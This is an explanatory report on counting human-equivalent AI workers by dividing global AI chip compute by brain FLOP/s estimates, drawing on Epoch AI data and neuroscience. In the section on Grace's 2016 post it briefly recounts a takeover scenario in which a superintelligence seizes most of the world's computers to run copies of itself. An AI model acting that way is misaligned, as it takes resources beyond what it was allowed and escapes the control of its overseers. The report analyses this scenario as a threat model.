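# Dividing global AI compute by brain FLOP/s to count human-equivalent AI workers

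## The calculation and where it came from

One way to estimate how many human-level AI workers the world could run is to divide the computing power of its existing AI chips by the computing power of a human brain. The calculation assumes that human-level AI has already been developed. The result can be compared with the roughly 8 billion people alive.

The count matters because a trained AI model is a file that can be copied. A company can start another copy wherever it has free chips, while a person takes two decades to raise and educate. The research group Epoch AI points out in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that the stock of AI chips can double in a year, far faster than the human population can. It argues that if a shortage of labour limits growth, AI that fully substituted for human workers could make economies grow many times faster.

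### The formula

Written out, the calculation is

N = C × s × u / B

N is the number of brains' worth of AI that can run at once. C is the peak computing power of the installed chips, s is the share of that power used to run models, u is the fraction of peak that the chips deliver in practice, and B is the computing power of one brain.

The unit for C is FLOP/s. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a computer, and FLOP/s is how many of these the computer does each second. Most of the arithmetic in modern AI happens on AI accelerators, chips built for neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. These chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, multiples of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates a Google TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*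 (Josh You, 2026) put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros) on numbers stored in 16 binary digits, so C is about 2×10^22 FLOP/s.

Companies use these chips for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which means running the model. Only inference produces an AI worker's output, and s is the share of computing power used for it. Epoch AI estimated that about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference in 2025. Companies can partly choose this share, since one that had just trained a human-level model could use its training chips to run it. Setting s to 1 gives the most workers the chips could support.

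Peak FLOP/s is a chip's rated maximum, and delivered FLOP/s is what real workloads get from it. Utilisation, u, is delivered FLOP/s as a share of peak. It is below 100% because the chip's arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30% for inference. Combined with the 44%, that would leave between 2% and 13% of peak FLOP/s for the workers.

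B, the brain's FLOP/s, is an estimate of the FLOP/s a computer would need to match a human brain's performance on tasks. An engineer can look up a chip's peak rate and measure what it delivers, but the brain's FLOP/s can't be measured directly because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. Many of the common estimates are built up from counts of neurons and synapses. They range from about 10^13 to 10^17, a factor of 10,000, with 10^15 in the middle on a logarithmic scale.

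Another way to count workers starts from the compute needed to run an actual language model instead of from B. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word long. Its active parameters are the weights it uses to produce one token. Each active parameter takes about 2 FLOP per token, so a model with 100 billion of them uses about 2×10^11 FLOP per token. Unlike the brain method, this one requires a judgement about how many tokens match an hour of human work.

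### From brains to workers

With s and u both set to 1, the sum for the chips of spring 2026 is short:

2×10^22 / 10^15 = 2×10^7

That is 20 million brain-equivalents running without pause, where a brain-equivalent is enough computing power to match a given estimate of the brain's. Each chip counts as one brain because an H100's peak happens to equal the middle brain estimate, which makes the example easy to remember. There would be one brain-equivalent for every 400 people alive.

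A brain-equivalent that runs nonstop works all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times the roughly 40 hours of a full-time employee. A human-equivalent worker is the AI labour that matches one person working ordinary hours, so the 20 million brain-equivalents amount to 84 million human-equivalent workers, about the population of Germany. This conversion assumes that an hour of the AI's work is worth an hour of a person's, with no allowance for differences in speed or quality.

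Published counts can confuse brains running continuously with human workers. In one example, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's inference chips perform 10^25 FLOP a day and that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. A brain running all day would use 8.6×10^19 FLOP, so the chips equal about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000 "workers". These workers never sleep, whereas the post's own method, which counts tokens, assumes that a human works eight hours a day. Matching the hours of 116,000 continuously running brains would take nearly 490,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

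### Earlier comparisons of computers with brains

Earlier work mostly compared one brain with one machine. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) scaled up from the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs the equivalent of 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions a second. The best supercomputers of the time managed a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. He did not consider using all the world's computers to run minds, and he doubted that anyone would use even one $20 million machine to imitate a human when millions of humans were available for less.

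In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as a low estimate of the brain's computing power and 10^17 as a high one. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5×10^12 operations a second, so in the formula's terms, N was between about 1/67,000 and 1/67. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008, and the high one between about 2015 and 2024.

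In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform 10^26 calculations a second, or somewhat over 10^16 each. Machines in total then had millions of times less, and he expected them to overtake human brains in the 2020s. As of spring 2026, AI accelerators together reach one five-thousandth of his total for human brains.

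Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* switched to counting the computing power produced each year. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, reconstructs the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10^17 calculations a second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new hardware would therefore add at least 10^26 calculations a second, as much as all human brains combined. AI Impacts objects that this compares one year's new machines with all living brains, when it should count all the machines in use. The two machine counts may be close if hardware lasts only a few years.

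*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) measured the world's stock of computing capacity. Hilbert and López tracked 60 technologies and found that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4×10^18 instructions a second in 2007. They divided this by the maximum number of nerve impulses a brain could fire, 10^17 a second, and got 64 people. The answer for 1999 was one person. This is the same division as N = C / B, but they used it only to give a sense of scale. A nerve impulse is not an instruction, and they did not suggest that the machines could do the work of 64 people.

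None of this had explained why the number of copies should matter. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a reason in a conference talk in October 2010, which Sandberg (2010) summarised the next day in *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will need about the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little for a second copy. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas, and by the time they find them the world has far more computing power than one human-level AI needs. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". Many copies, or faster and bigger ones, could then run at once, and the change would be sudden. The two cases therefore differ in how large N is when the first human-level AI arrives.

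### Grace's count of 2016

Katja Grace's *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, posted on the AI Impacts site on 4 September 2016, combined a measurement of the world's computing hardware with the question of how many copies of an AI it could run. The post began with a familiar takeover story, in which a new superintelligence steals most of the world's computers to run more of itself. How frightening that should be depends on how much hardware there is and how efficiently it can be turned into intelligence. There was no evidence about that efficiency, because nobody had yet turned any hardware into general AI.

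Grace used the brain because it is a known case of hardware producing intelligent behaviour. Its efficiency must therefore lie within the possible range, and one data point is better than none. She added that some routes to AI, especially brain emulation (copying a brain's workings into software), might end up about as efficient as a brain. The first reason is sound but gives only loose guidance. Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes* illustrates a similar inference with someone who has seen one bridge and can work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough for another, but doesn't know how few would do.

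Her hardware total, 2×10^20 to 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s, covered computers of every kind and came from AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*. The world spent very roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015. The cheapest hardware cost about $3 per 10^9 FLOP/s, so that money bought between 10^20 and 5×10^20 FLOP/s. Counting three years of purchases as still in use gives 3×10^20 to 1.5×10^21. AI Impacts thought the truth was probably somewhat lower, so it reduced the bottom of the range to 7.5×10^19. It then raised the bottom to 2×10^20, because Hilbert and López had already found about that much capacity in 2007, including special-purpose chips.

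For the brain, Grace used published figures from 3×10^13 to 10^25, with a median of 10^18. Dividing each by each gives the following.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brains, at 2×10^20 FLOP/s of hardware | Brains, at 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^13 | 6.7 million | 50 million |
| 10^18 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 10^25 | 0.00002 | 0.00015 |

Grace reported a median result of about a hundred or a thousand extra brains, and a ceiling of under a hundred million, around 1% of the world's population. At the median, whoever seized every computer on Earth would gain about as many minds as a project, such as Facebook, that spent a few hundred million dollars a year on wages. She thought this would make them a serious rival to other organisations but would not dwarf everything else going on. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2022 argument involved hundreds of millions of AI copies, reached a much more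 alarming conclusion.

The division was not quite new even at AI Impacts. *Global computing capacity*, which AI Impacts (2016) published in February, gives the same range of 200 to 1,500 minds and the same maximum of 50 million, though AI Impacts kept revising the page until 2020. On both pages, the caption under the graph of projected brains swaps the two totals for world hardware, which differ by a factor of 7.5, giving "high" as 2×10^20 and "low" as 1.5×10^21. This does not affect the results in the text, but Grace says the line for a median brain and "high" hardware is probably the most plausible, and readers cannot be sure which total she meant.

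Her median is a thousand times the worked example's 10^15, and much of the gap comes from the kind of estimate it is based on. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the FLOP/s needed to emulate a brain: 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the cells' detailed electrical behaviour and 10^25 for their metabolism as well. Simulating how a brain works may take far more compute than matching what it can do, and an employer would need only the latter. At 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, the chips of spring 2026 would run 20,000 brain-equivalents, compared with 20 million at 10^15.

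Grace also projected the count fifty years ahead but told readers not to trust the result. The default assumed that hardware would grow 25% a year, which multiplies the stock about 70,000 times in half a century. That takes it from the equivalent of 1,500 brains to roughly 100 million, still far short of the human population. A faster projection used 86%, the rate for special-purpose chips around 2007, which Grace did not think would last. Hardware has grown faster than the default so far. Growth of 25% a year from the end of 2015 would have brought the world's computers of every kind to between 2×10^21 and 1.5×10^22 FLOP/s by spring 2026, but AI accelerators alone had reached 2×10^22 by then. Some of the difference may come from precision, since chips do 16-bit arithmetic faster than the 32-bit arithmetic that makers usually quoted in 2015. The starting figure was also uncertain. AI Impacts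 now marks its 2016 total as out of date and possibly wrong even for 2015, and refers readers to its later count of GPUs and TPUs, which put the world's GPUs alone at about 4×10^21 FLOP/s.

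## How much AI compute is installed

Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, so the worked example's 20 million H100-equivalents is an estimate. Epoch AI made it by inferring sales largely from financial reports and adding up the chips' computing power.

### From sales to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI tracks five designers of AI accelerators: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It combines revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out how many chips of each model they sold each quarter. As a hypothetical example, if a company earned $12 billion from a chip priced at $40,000, it sold 300,000 of them. If the chip has 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, those sales add 750,000 H100-equivalents. The world total is the sum over all models and quarters.

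Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster, so counting chips alone would have understated the growth.

Epoch AI has better evidence for some chip designers than for others. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware and has disclosed how many chips it shipped from two recent generations, Hopper and Blackwell, which helps Epoch AI check its estimates. Google has been the only direct customer for its own TPUs, so Epoch AI prices them at what Google pays Broadcom and its other suppliers. Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's large data centres imply a minimum number, but the central estimate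 relies on indirect evidence. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate.

Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the total computing power, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), so the largest part of the total is also the best known. The count leaves out smaller chip designers, but Epoch AI thinks the five designers it tracks account for the large majority of the world's AI compute.

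### The total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder, a technology news site, dates that release to 8 January 2026. In May, Josh You estimated that companies had sold about 16 million by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December.

Buyers need time to install the chips. If a chip starts running one quarter after its sale, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 were all running by about the end of March 2026. The worked example therefore describes the chips in operation in spring 2026. Total sales by then were higher, probably around 25 million if sales kept growing at the recent rate.

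Two published growth rates describe the AI computing power being added, not the total installed. Emberson found growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In October 2026, You found about 2.5 times a year since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Emberson's title suggests a rate for all the chips in the world, but he also fitted his trend to the computing power sold in each quarter. The rates differ mainly because the earlier fit includes 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge and, by Epoch AI's estimate, additions grew roughly sixfold.

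The stock is everything sold so far, and additions are what companies sell in one quarter or year. In You's figures, the stock tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million, so additions were about 13.3 million. That was 2.7 times the additions of 2024, which must have been about 4.9 million, leaving only about 1.7 million sold before 2024. When additions grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. If their growth slows, the stock's growth also slows, but with a delay.

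Epoch AI sees some evidence that additions have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. Any slowdown might also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

The stock has grown a lot since the spring. Companies added about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly additions kept growing 2.5 times a year, companies had sold about 40 million in total by the end of September 2026. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the peak 8-bit computing power of AI chips grew 2.6 times in a year. If that year ended in September, the stock grew from 16 million to about 42 million. Using either figure in the worked example would roughly double the number of workers.

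### Number formats

Halving the number of bits used to store each number generally doubles a chip's FLOP/s, according to Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2×10^15 at 8 bits, so switching to 8 bits raises C for the same 20 million H100-equivalents from 2×10^22 to 4×10^22.

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by the H100's. It uses 8-bit rates because it understands that companies now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference and that the major labs also use them for training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which applies the same unit to individual developers, uses the 16-bit rate for chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit rather than 16-bit rates has little effect on the number of H100-equivalents, since most chips speed up by about the same factor as the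 H100 when they switch to 8 bits. The choice does affect the total when an analyst converts H100-equivalents back into FLOP/s. The worked example multiplies by the H100's 16-bit rate, which gives the lower total.

Some newer chips can compute with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s a peak of 1.08×10^18 FLOP/s at 4 bits, or 1.5×10^16 per chip. That is about three times the chip's 8-bit rate, so the rule that halving the bits doubles the rate is only approximate. Shorter numbers are less precise, so a developer can use them only if the model still performs well. The right C for a human-level AI depends on how short its numbers can be, which nobody can know before someone builds it.

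### Chips that aren't running models

Epoch AI aims to count chips once they are delivered, but some delivered chips can't run yet because they lack a building or power. You estimated that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay between sale and operation was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. These delays remove between a fifth and two fifths of the total because so many of the chips are new. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The delay from sale to operation may be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company has the chips, for example when it sells them to a server maker first.

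Whether old chips are still in use matters much less. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, and experts disagree about how long AI chips last. But chips sold before 2024 had about 9% of the computing power of all those sold by the end of 2025, so C would fall by only that much even if every one had been scrapped.

A bigger reduction comes from other uses of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference in 2025, but OpenAI trains large language models and sells access to them, and many of the world's AI chips belong to companies with different needs. According to outside estimates reported by You, Meta used about half its AI chips in mid-2025 to choose which posts and adverts to show its users. Other chips generate images and video or run models for biology. All of these uses are inference too, so a high worldwide share of inference would not mean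 that most chips were running anything like an AI worker.

In the formula, s can mean the share of chips that run general-purpose AI today, which may be well below 44% worldwide. It can also mean the share that owners would switch to AI workers if they could, which depends on how much those workers would earn. Meta, for example, could decide that its chips were worth more for running AI engineers than for selling adverts. The worked example uses the second meaning and sets s to 1.

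### Who holds the chips

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held an estimated quarter of the world total and Meta about 10%. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China.

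The companies with the best-known models mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and You converted this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents using the power draw of Nvidia's chips. As a check, he calculated that OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 would rent a broadly similar amount at plausible prices. His estimate equals 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, depending on how many of the chips sold were already running. It excludes the chips Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add another 25%.

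By You's estimate, Anthropic had at least 1 million H100-equivalents and Elon Musk's xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google's and Meta's AI labs are harder to assess because they share chips with the rest of their companies. You's first guess was that each lab had about half of its parent's compute. On these figures, the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. A count of workers for OpenAI alone would therefore be around a tenth of the worldwide count.

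### Memory and links between chips

Peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to how much AI a chip can run. Epoch AI shows why with the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

The rack first processes all the input tokens at once (prefill), then produces the output one token at a time (decoding). At each decoding step, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one step takes at least 0.87 milliseconds and a thousand steps take at least 0.87 seconds. The arithmetic for the whole request, including prefill, takes only about 1.5 milliseconds. With a single user, the rack's arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than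 99% of the time.

Operators get around this by serving many users at once, because reading the weights once can produce a token for each user. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, the arithmetic takes as long as the memory traffic when the rack serves about 870 users. Beyond that, adding users slows the output for each user without increasing the total.

In practice, chips run below their rated speeds. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 benchmark runs of a nearly identical model and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. The memory figure is probably low partly because of time spent on communication between chips.

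Generating tokens faster for each user also reduces the total a system can produce. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two tests of a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. With five requests at a time, the rack produced about 800 tokens a second in total, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced about 49,000 a second, some 60 times as many, but only 32 for each user. An AI worker that has to run fast would therefore use far more hardware than one that can run slowly.

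Chips also produce fewer tokens per second when the input is longer, because the model stores data about all the earlier tokens in a memory area called the KV cache and reads it back for every new token. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. The estimate fell to 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, a realistic amount for an AI agent working on a large piece of software.

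These figures allow a rough check on utilisation. Kimi K2.6 uses about 6.4×10^10 FLOP per token, and with short inputs the chips process nine tokens for each token of output. Producing 20 billion output tokens per second therefore takes about 1.2×10^22 FLOP/s, or 27% of the chips' combined 4-bit peak. With long inputs the share is about 10%. Both shares are within the 5% to 30% range that Epoch AI assumes. They exclude the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with text length, so actual utilisation would be higher.

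The check also shows that C and u must refer to the same number format. The 27% is a share of the 4-bit peak. The same output would be more than 100% of the 16-bit peak that the worked example uses. Multiplying a 16-bit C by a utilisation measured at 4 bits would therefore underestimate the number of workers several times over.

### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which takes these limits into account. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) compares chips by how much inference they can do, considering memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index rates each chip as a multiple of the GB300. Nexithon Technologies reports that, for AI agent work, the index rates one GB300 at about 25 H100s, even though the GB300's peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.

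Memory size alone could account for much of the gap. A Kimi K2.6 request with 128,000 tokens of input needs about 4.5 gigabytes of cache. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough for the model's weights and about 4,500 requests, or 62 per chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and companies usually install them in servers of eight. Such a server has room for the same weights and about 31 requests, or four per chip. An operator could free some memory by spreading the model over several servers, but the links between servers are slower than those inside one.

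Those links measurably increase capacity per chip. The index rates GB300s in groups of 72 at about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although both use Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra silicon. A separate test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding-agent sessions to measure how many agents a system can serve at acceptable speed. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that the GB300 achieved a 20-fold gain on this test over the generation that includes the H100. That is close to the index's 25-fold figure, though the two measure slightly different things.

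In the formula, this difference belongs in u. If a GB300 does 25 times an H100's agent work with 2.5 times its peak FLOP/s, it does ten times as much work per unit of peak FLOP/s. A single utilisation figure for all the world's chips hides this difference, and the average changes as new chips replace old ones. Li combined the index with the sales data and found that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Agent work per unit of peak FLOP/s therefore grew about 1.8 times. In May, Epoch AI had expected capacity to grow about 3.4 times a year for a model of fixed size.

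A forecast that assumes constant utilisation would miss this extra growth. The amount missed depends on the type of work. The index models agents that handle long texts, and the newest chips have a smaller advantage on work that is less limited by memory. A human-level AI might use its hardware as those agents do, or quite differently.

### How uncertain each factor is

The table gives each range in orders of magnitude, where a factor of two is 0.3. If all the errors ran in the same direction, the first six rows would multiply to a factor of about 100, or two orders of magnitude. This total excludes the last row because it overlaps with utilisation. By comparison, common estimates of the brain's FLOP/s span four orders of magnitude.

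| Factor | Range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips sold | About a factor of 2 (Epoch AI's typical 90% interval) | 0.3 |
| Number format | 2×10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 4×10^22 at 8 bits | 0.3 |
| Chips not yet running | 12 million to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 0.2 |
| Retired chips | Up to 9% of the total | Under 0.1 |
| Share used for inference | 44% (OpenAI in 2025) to 100% | 0.4 |
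| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 0.8 |
| Agent work per unit of peak FLOP/s | Ten times higher for a GB300 than for an H100 | 1.0 |

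## Counting the brain's operations from neurons and synapses

The usual range for B, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the answer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses his middle estimate of 10^15 rather than deriving a new one.

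Carlsmith's main method counts the signals that pass between brain cells and estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce their effects. It assumes that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model could leave out most of the cell's chemistry and still perform the same function. He gave this method more weight than three others, which start from the brain's functions, energy use and communication.

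### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in receiving and sending signals. It receives most signals on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body like the roots of a tree. It sends signals along a fibre called the axon, which splits into many endings. Each ending meets another neuron, usually at a dendrite, and the point where they meet is called a synapse.

Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across a neuron's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its axon. When the spike arrives at a synapse, the axon ending can release chemicals that cross a tiny gap and change the voltage of the next neuron. The size of that change depends on the synapse's strength, called its weight.

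Carlsmith's basic unit is one spike arriving at one synapse, so a neuron with 5,000 outgoing synapses produces 5,000 of these events each time it fires.

### The multiplication

The calculation has three inputs:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

The low values give 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high values give 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17.

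| Input | Low | High | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 2 |

The FLOP per spike accounts for half of the spread and has the least direct evidence behind it. The logarithmic midpoints of the ranges give about 3×10^14 × 0.3 × 10, or roughly the 10^15 of the worked example. Carlsmith rounded heavily and did not choose the ends of the range by any strict rule, so the range is not a confidence interval.

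Neurons are easier to count than synapses. In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain, with an uncertainty of about 8 billion. Synapses start to decay soon after death, and they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found were between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total. AI Impacts gives a much narrower range of 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14. If that range is right, uncertainty about the number of synapses contributes a factor of less than two to the spread in estimates of the brain's operations.

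The assumed firing rate is the input that has changed most since the early estimates. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several authors used a rate like that as the average. In 1998, Bostrom reached his high estimate of 10^17 operations a second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. In 1999, Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations a second each.

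Carlsmith thinks these rates are much too high, mainly because spikes use energy. In 2003 Lennie calculated from the energy supply that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire 0.16 times a second on average. When he used assumptions that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 a second would take more than the whole body uses.

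Recordings from living brains mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, but they may be biased towards active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to assume 1 to 10 spikes a second, but he gave more weight to the energy calculation, so he used 0.1 to 1. An average of 10 would raise the top of his range to 10^18 FLOP/s.

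The low value of 1 FLOP per spike represents a single addition, in which the computer adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't need to multiply the weight by the strength of the input first, as an artificial neural network would, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since published estimates put a synapse's weight at roughly 5 bits or fewer and a neuron's voltage at 6 or 7. The chips in the worked example would run 40 million brain-equivalents at their 8-bit speed, instead of 20 million.

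The high value of 100 allows for more detail. It starts from one published guess, Sarpeshkar's 2010 figure of 40 FLOP to reproduce how a spike's effect on the next neuron builds up and fades over several milliseconds. Carlsmith rounded up to leave room for other complications, such as the role of chance. Some synapses release their chemicals after fewer than 10% of spikes, others after more than 90%. A computer can imitate this with random numbers, which take little computation, unless the brain controls the randomness in some complex way. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered that an open question.

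*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) uses almost the same rule as Carlsmith's low value. For each spike a neuron fires, the paper counts one FLOP fewer than the neuron has synapses, because adding 1,000 inputs takes 999 additions.

Both calculations count work only when there is a spike. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, even if no spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond and one FLOP per update, these simulations would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith regards the idle updates as an engineering problem that better hardware could avoid. However, today's AI chips often spend time multiplying by zero, so a program that worked like the brain might need more chips than his count implies.

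### Deciding when a neuron fires

A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires, which takes a non-negligible amount of computation. There are at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but in Carlsmith's calculation each synapse receives a spike at most about once a second, while a typical neuron model updates 1,000 times a second. The total number of neuron updates is therefore roughly the same as the number of spikes to process at synapses.

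| Neuron model | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |

ReLU is a rule from artificial neural networks that passes on a positive total and turns a negative one into zero. Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates the flow of charged particles through the neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks this model is more detailed than necessary, so he used it for the top of his range.

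The compute estimates for the two biological models come from a comparison that Izhikevich published in 2004, which Carlsmith did not verify. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still refers readers to the same comparison. It puts simple models at tens of FLOP per neuron per millisecond and detailed ones at hundreds to thousands. For 10^11 neurons, the simple models would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s and the detailed ones 10^16 to somewhat over 10^17 FLOP/s.

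Simple models have predicted real spikes with some success. In 2001, Keat and colleagues modelled neurons from the retina and the next stage of the visual system. Their simulated spikes matched the real ones about as closely as a neuron's responses to repeats of the same stimulus matched each other. In a 2012 review by Naud and Gerstner, simple models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex.

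The experiments in that review injected current directly into the cell body, so they did not test what happens in the dendrites. Researchers also don't know how accurate a model has to be, because they don't know what most neurons are for. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus pointed out to Carlsmith that standard measures of accuracy ignore what a signal means, so a model could score well and still miss the few spikes that signal a tiger in the bushes.

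### Learning

Neurons and synapses change with experience. Carlsmith included the cost of this because learning a new task is itself something a brain can do.

Several models of learning need little computation. In Hebbian models, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the neurons it connects, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, runs backwards through the network after each forward pass, which roughly doubles the computation. Benna and Fusi proposed a model in which each synapse has several interacting variables, so that new memories don't quickly overwrite old ones. Carlsmith estimated very loosely that this would multiply the computation by 2 to 30. He concluded that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse would cover most of these possibilities.

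Some of the changes are also slow. Synapses often sit on small bumps called dendritic spines, and in adult mice only 3% to 5% of the spines appeared or disappeared over two weeks. A computer could use many operations to simulate each such change without adding much to the total. Lennie estimated that more than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. This is weaker evidence that learning adds little to the total, because chemistry that uses little of a cell's energy can take many operations to simulate.

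Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in his method. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so learning could require much more computation.

If synapses, firing and learning each took 10^17 FLOP/s, the total would be 3×10^17. Carlsmith ignored this factor of three because the ranges are so rough. Including it would reduce the number of workers in the worked example by two thirds.

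### Glia, gap junctions and other signals

The brain also has signals that don't pass through ordinary synapses. Carlsmith accepts that some of them matter but doubts that they add much to the total.

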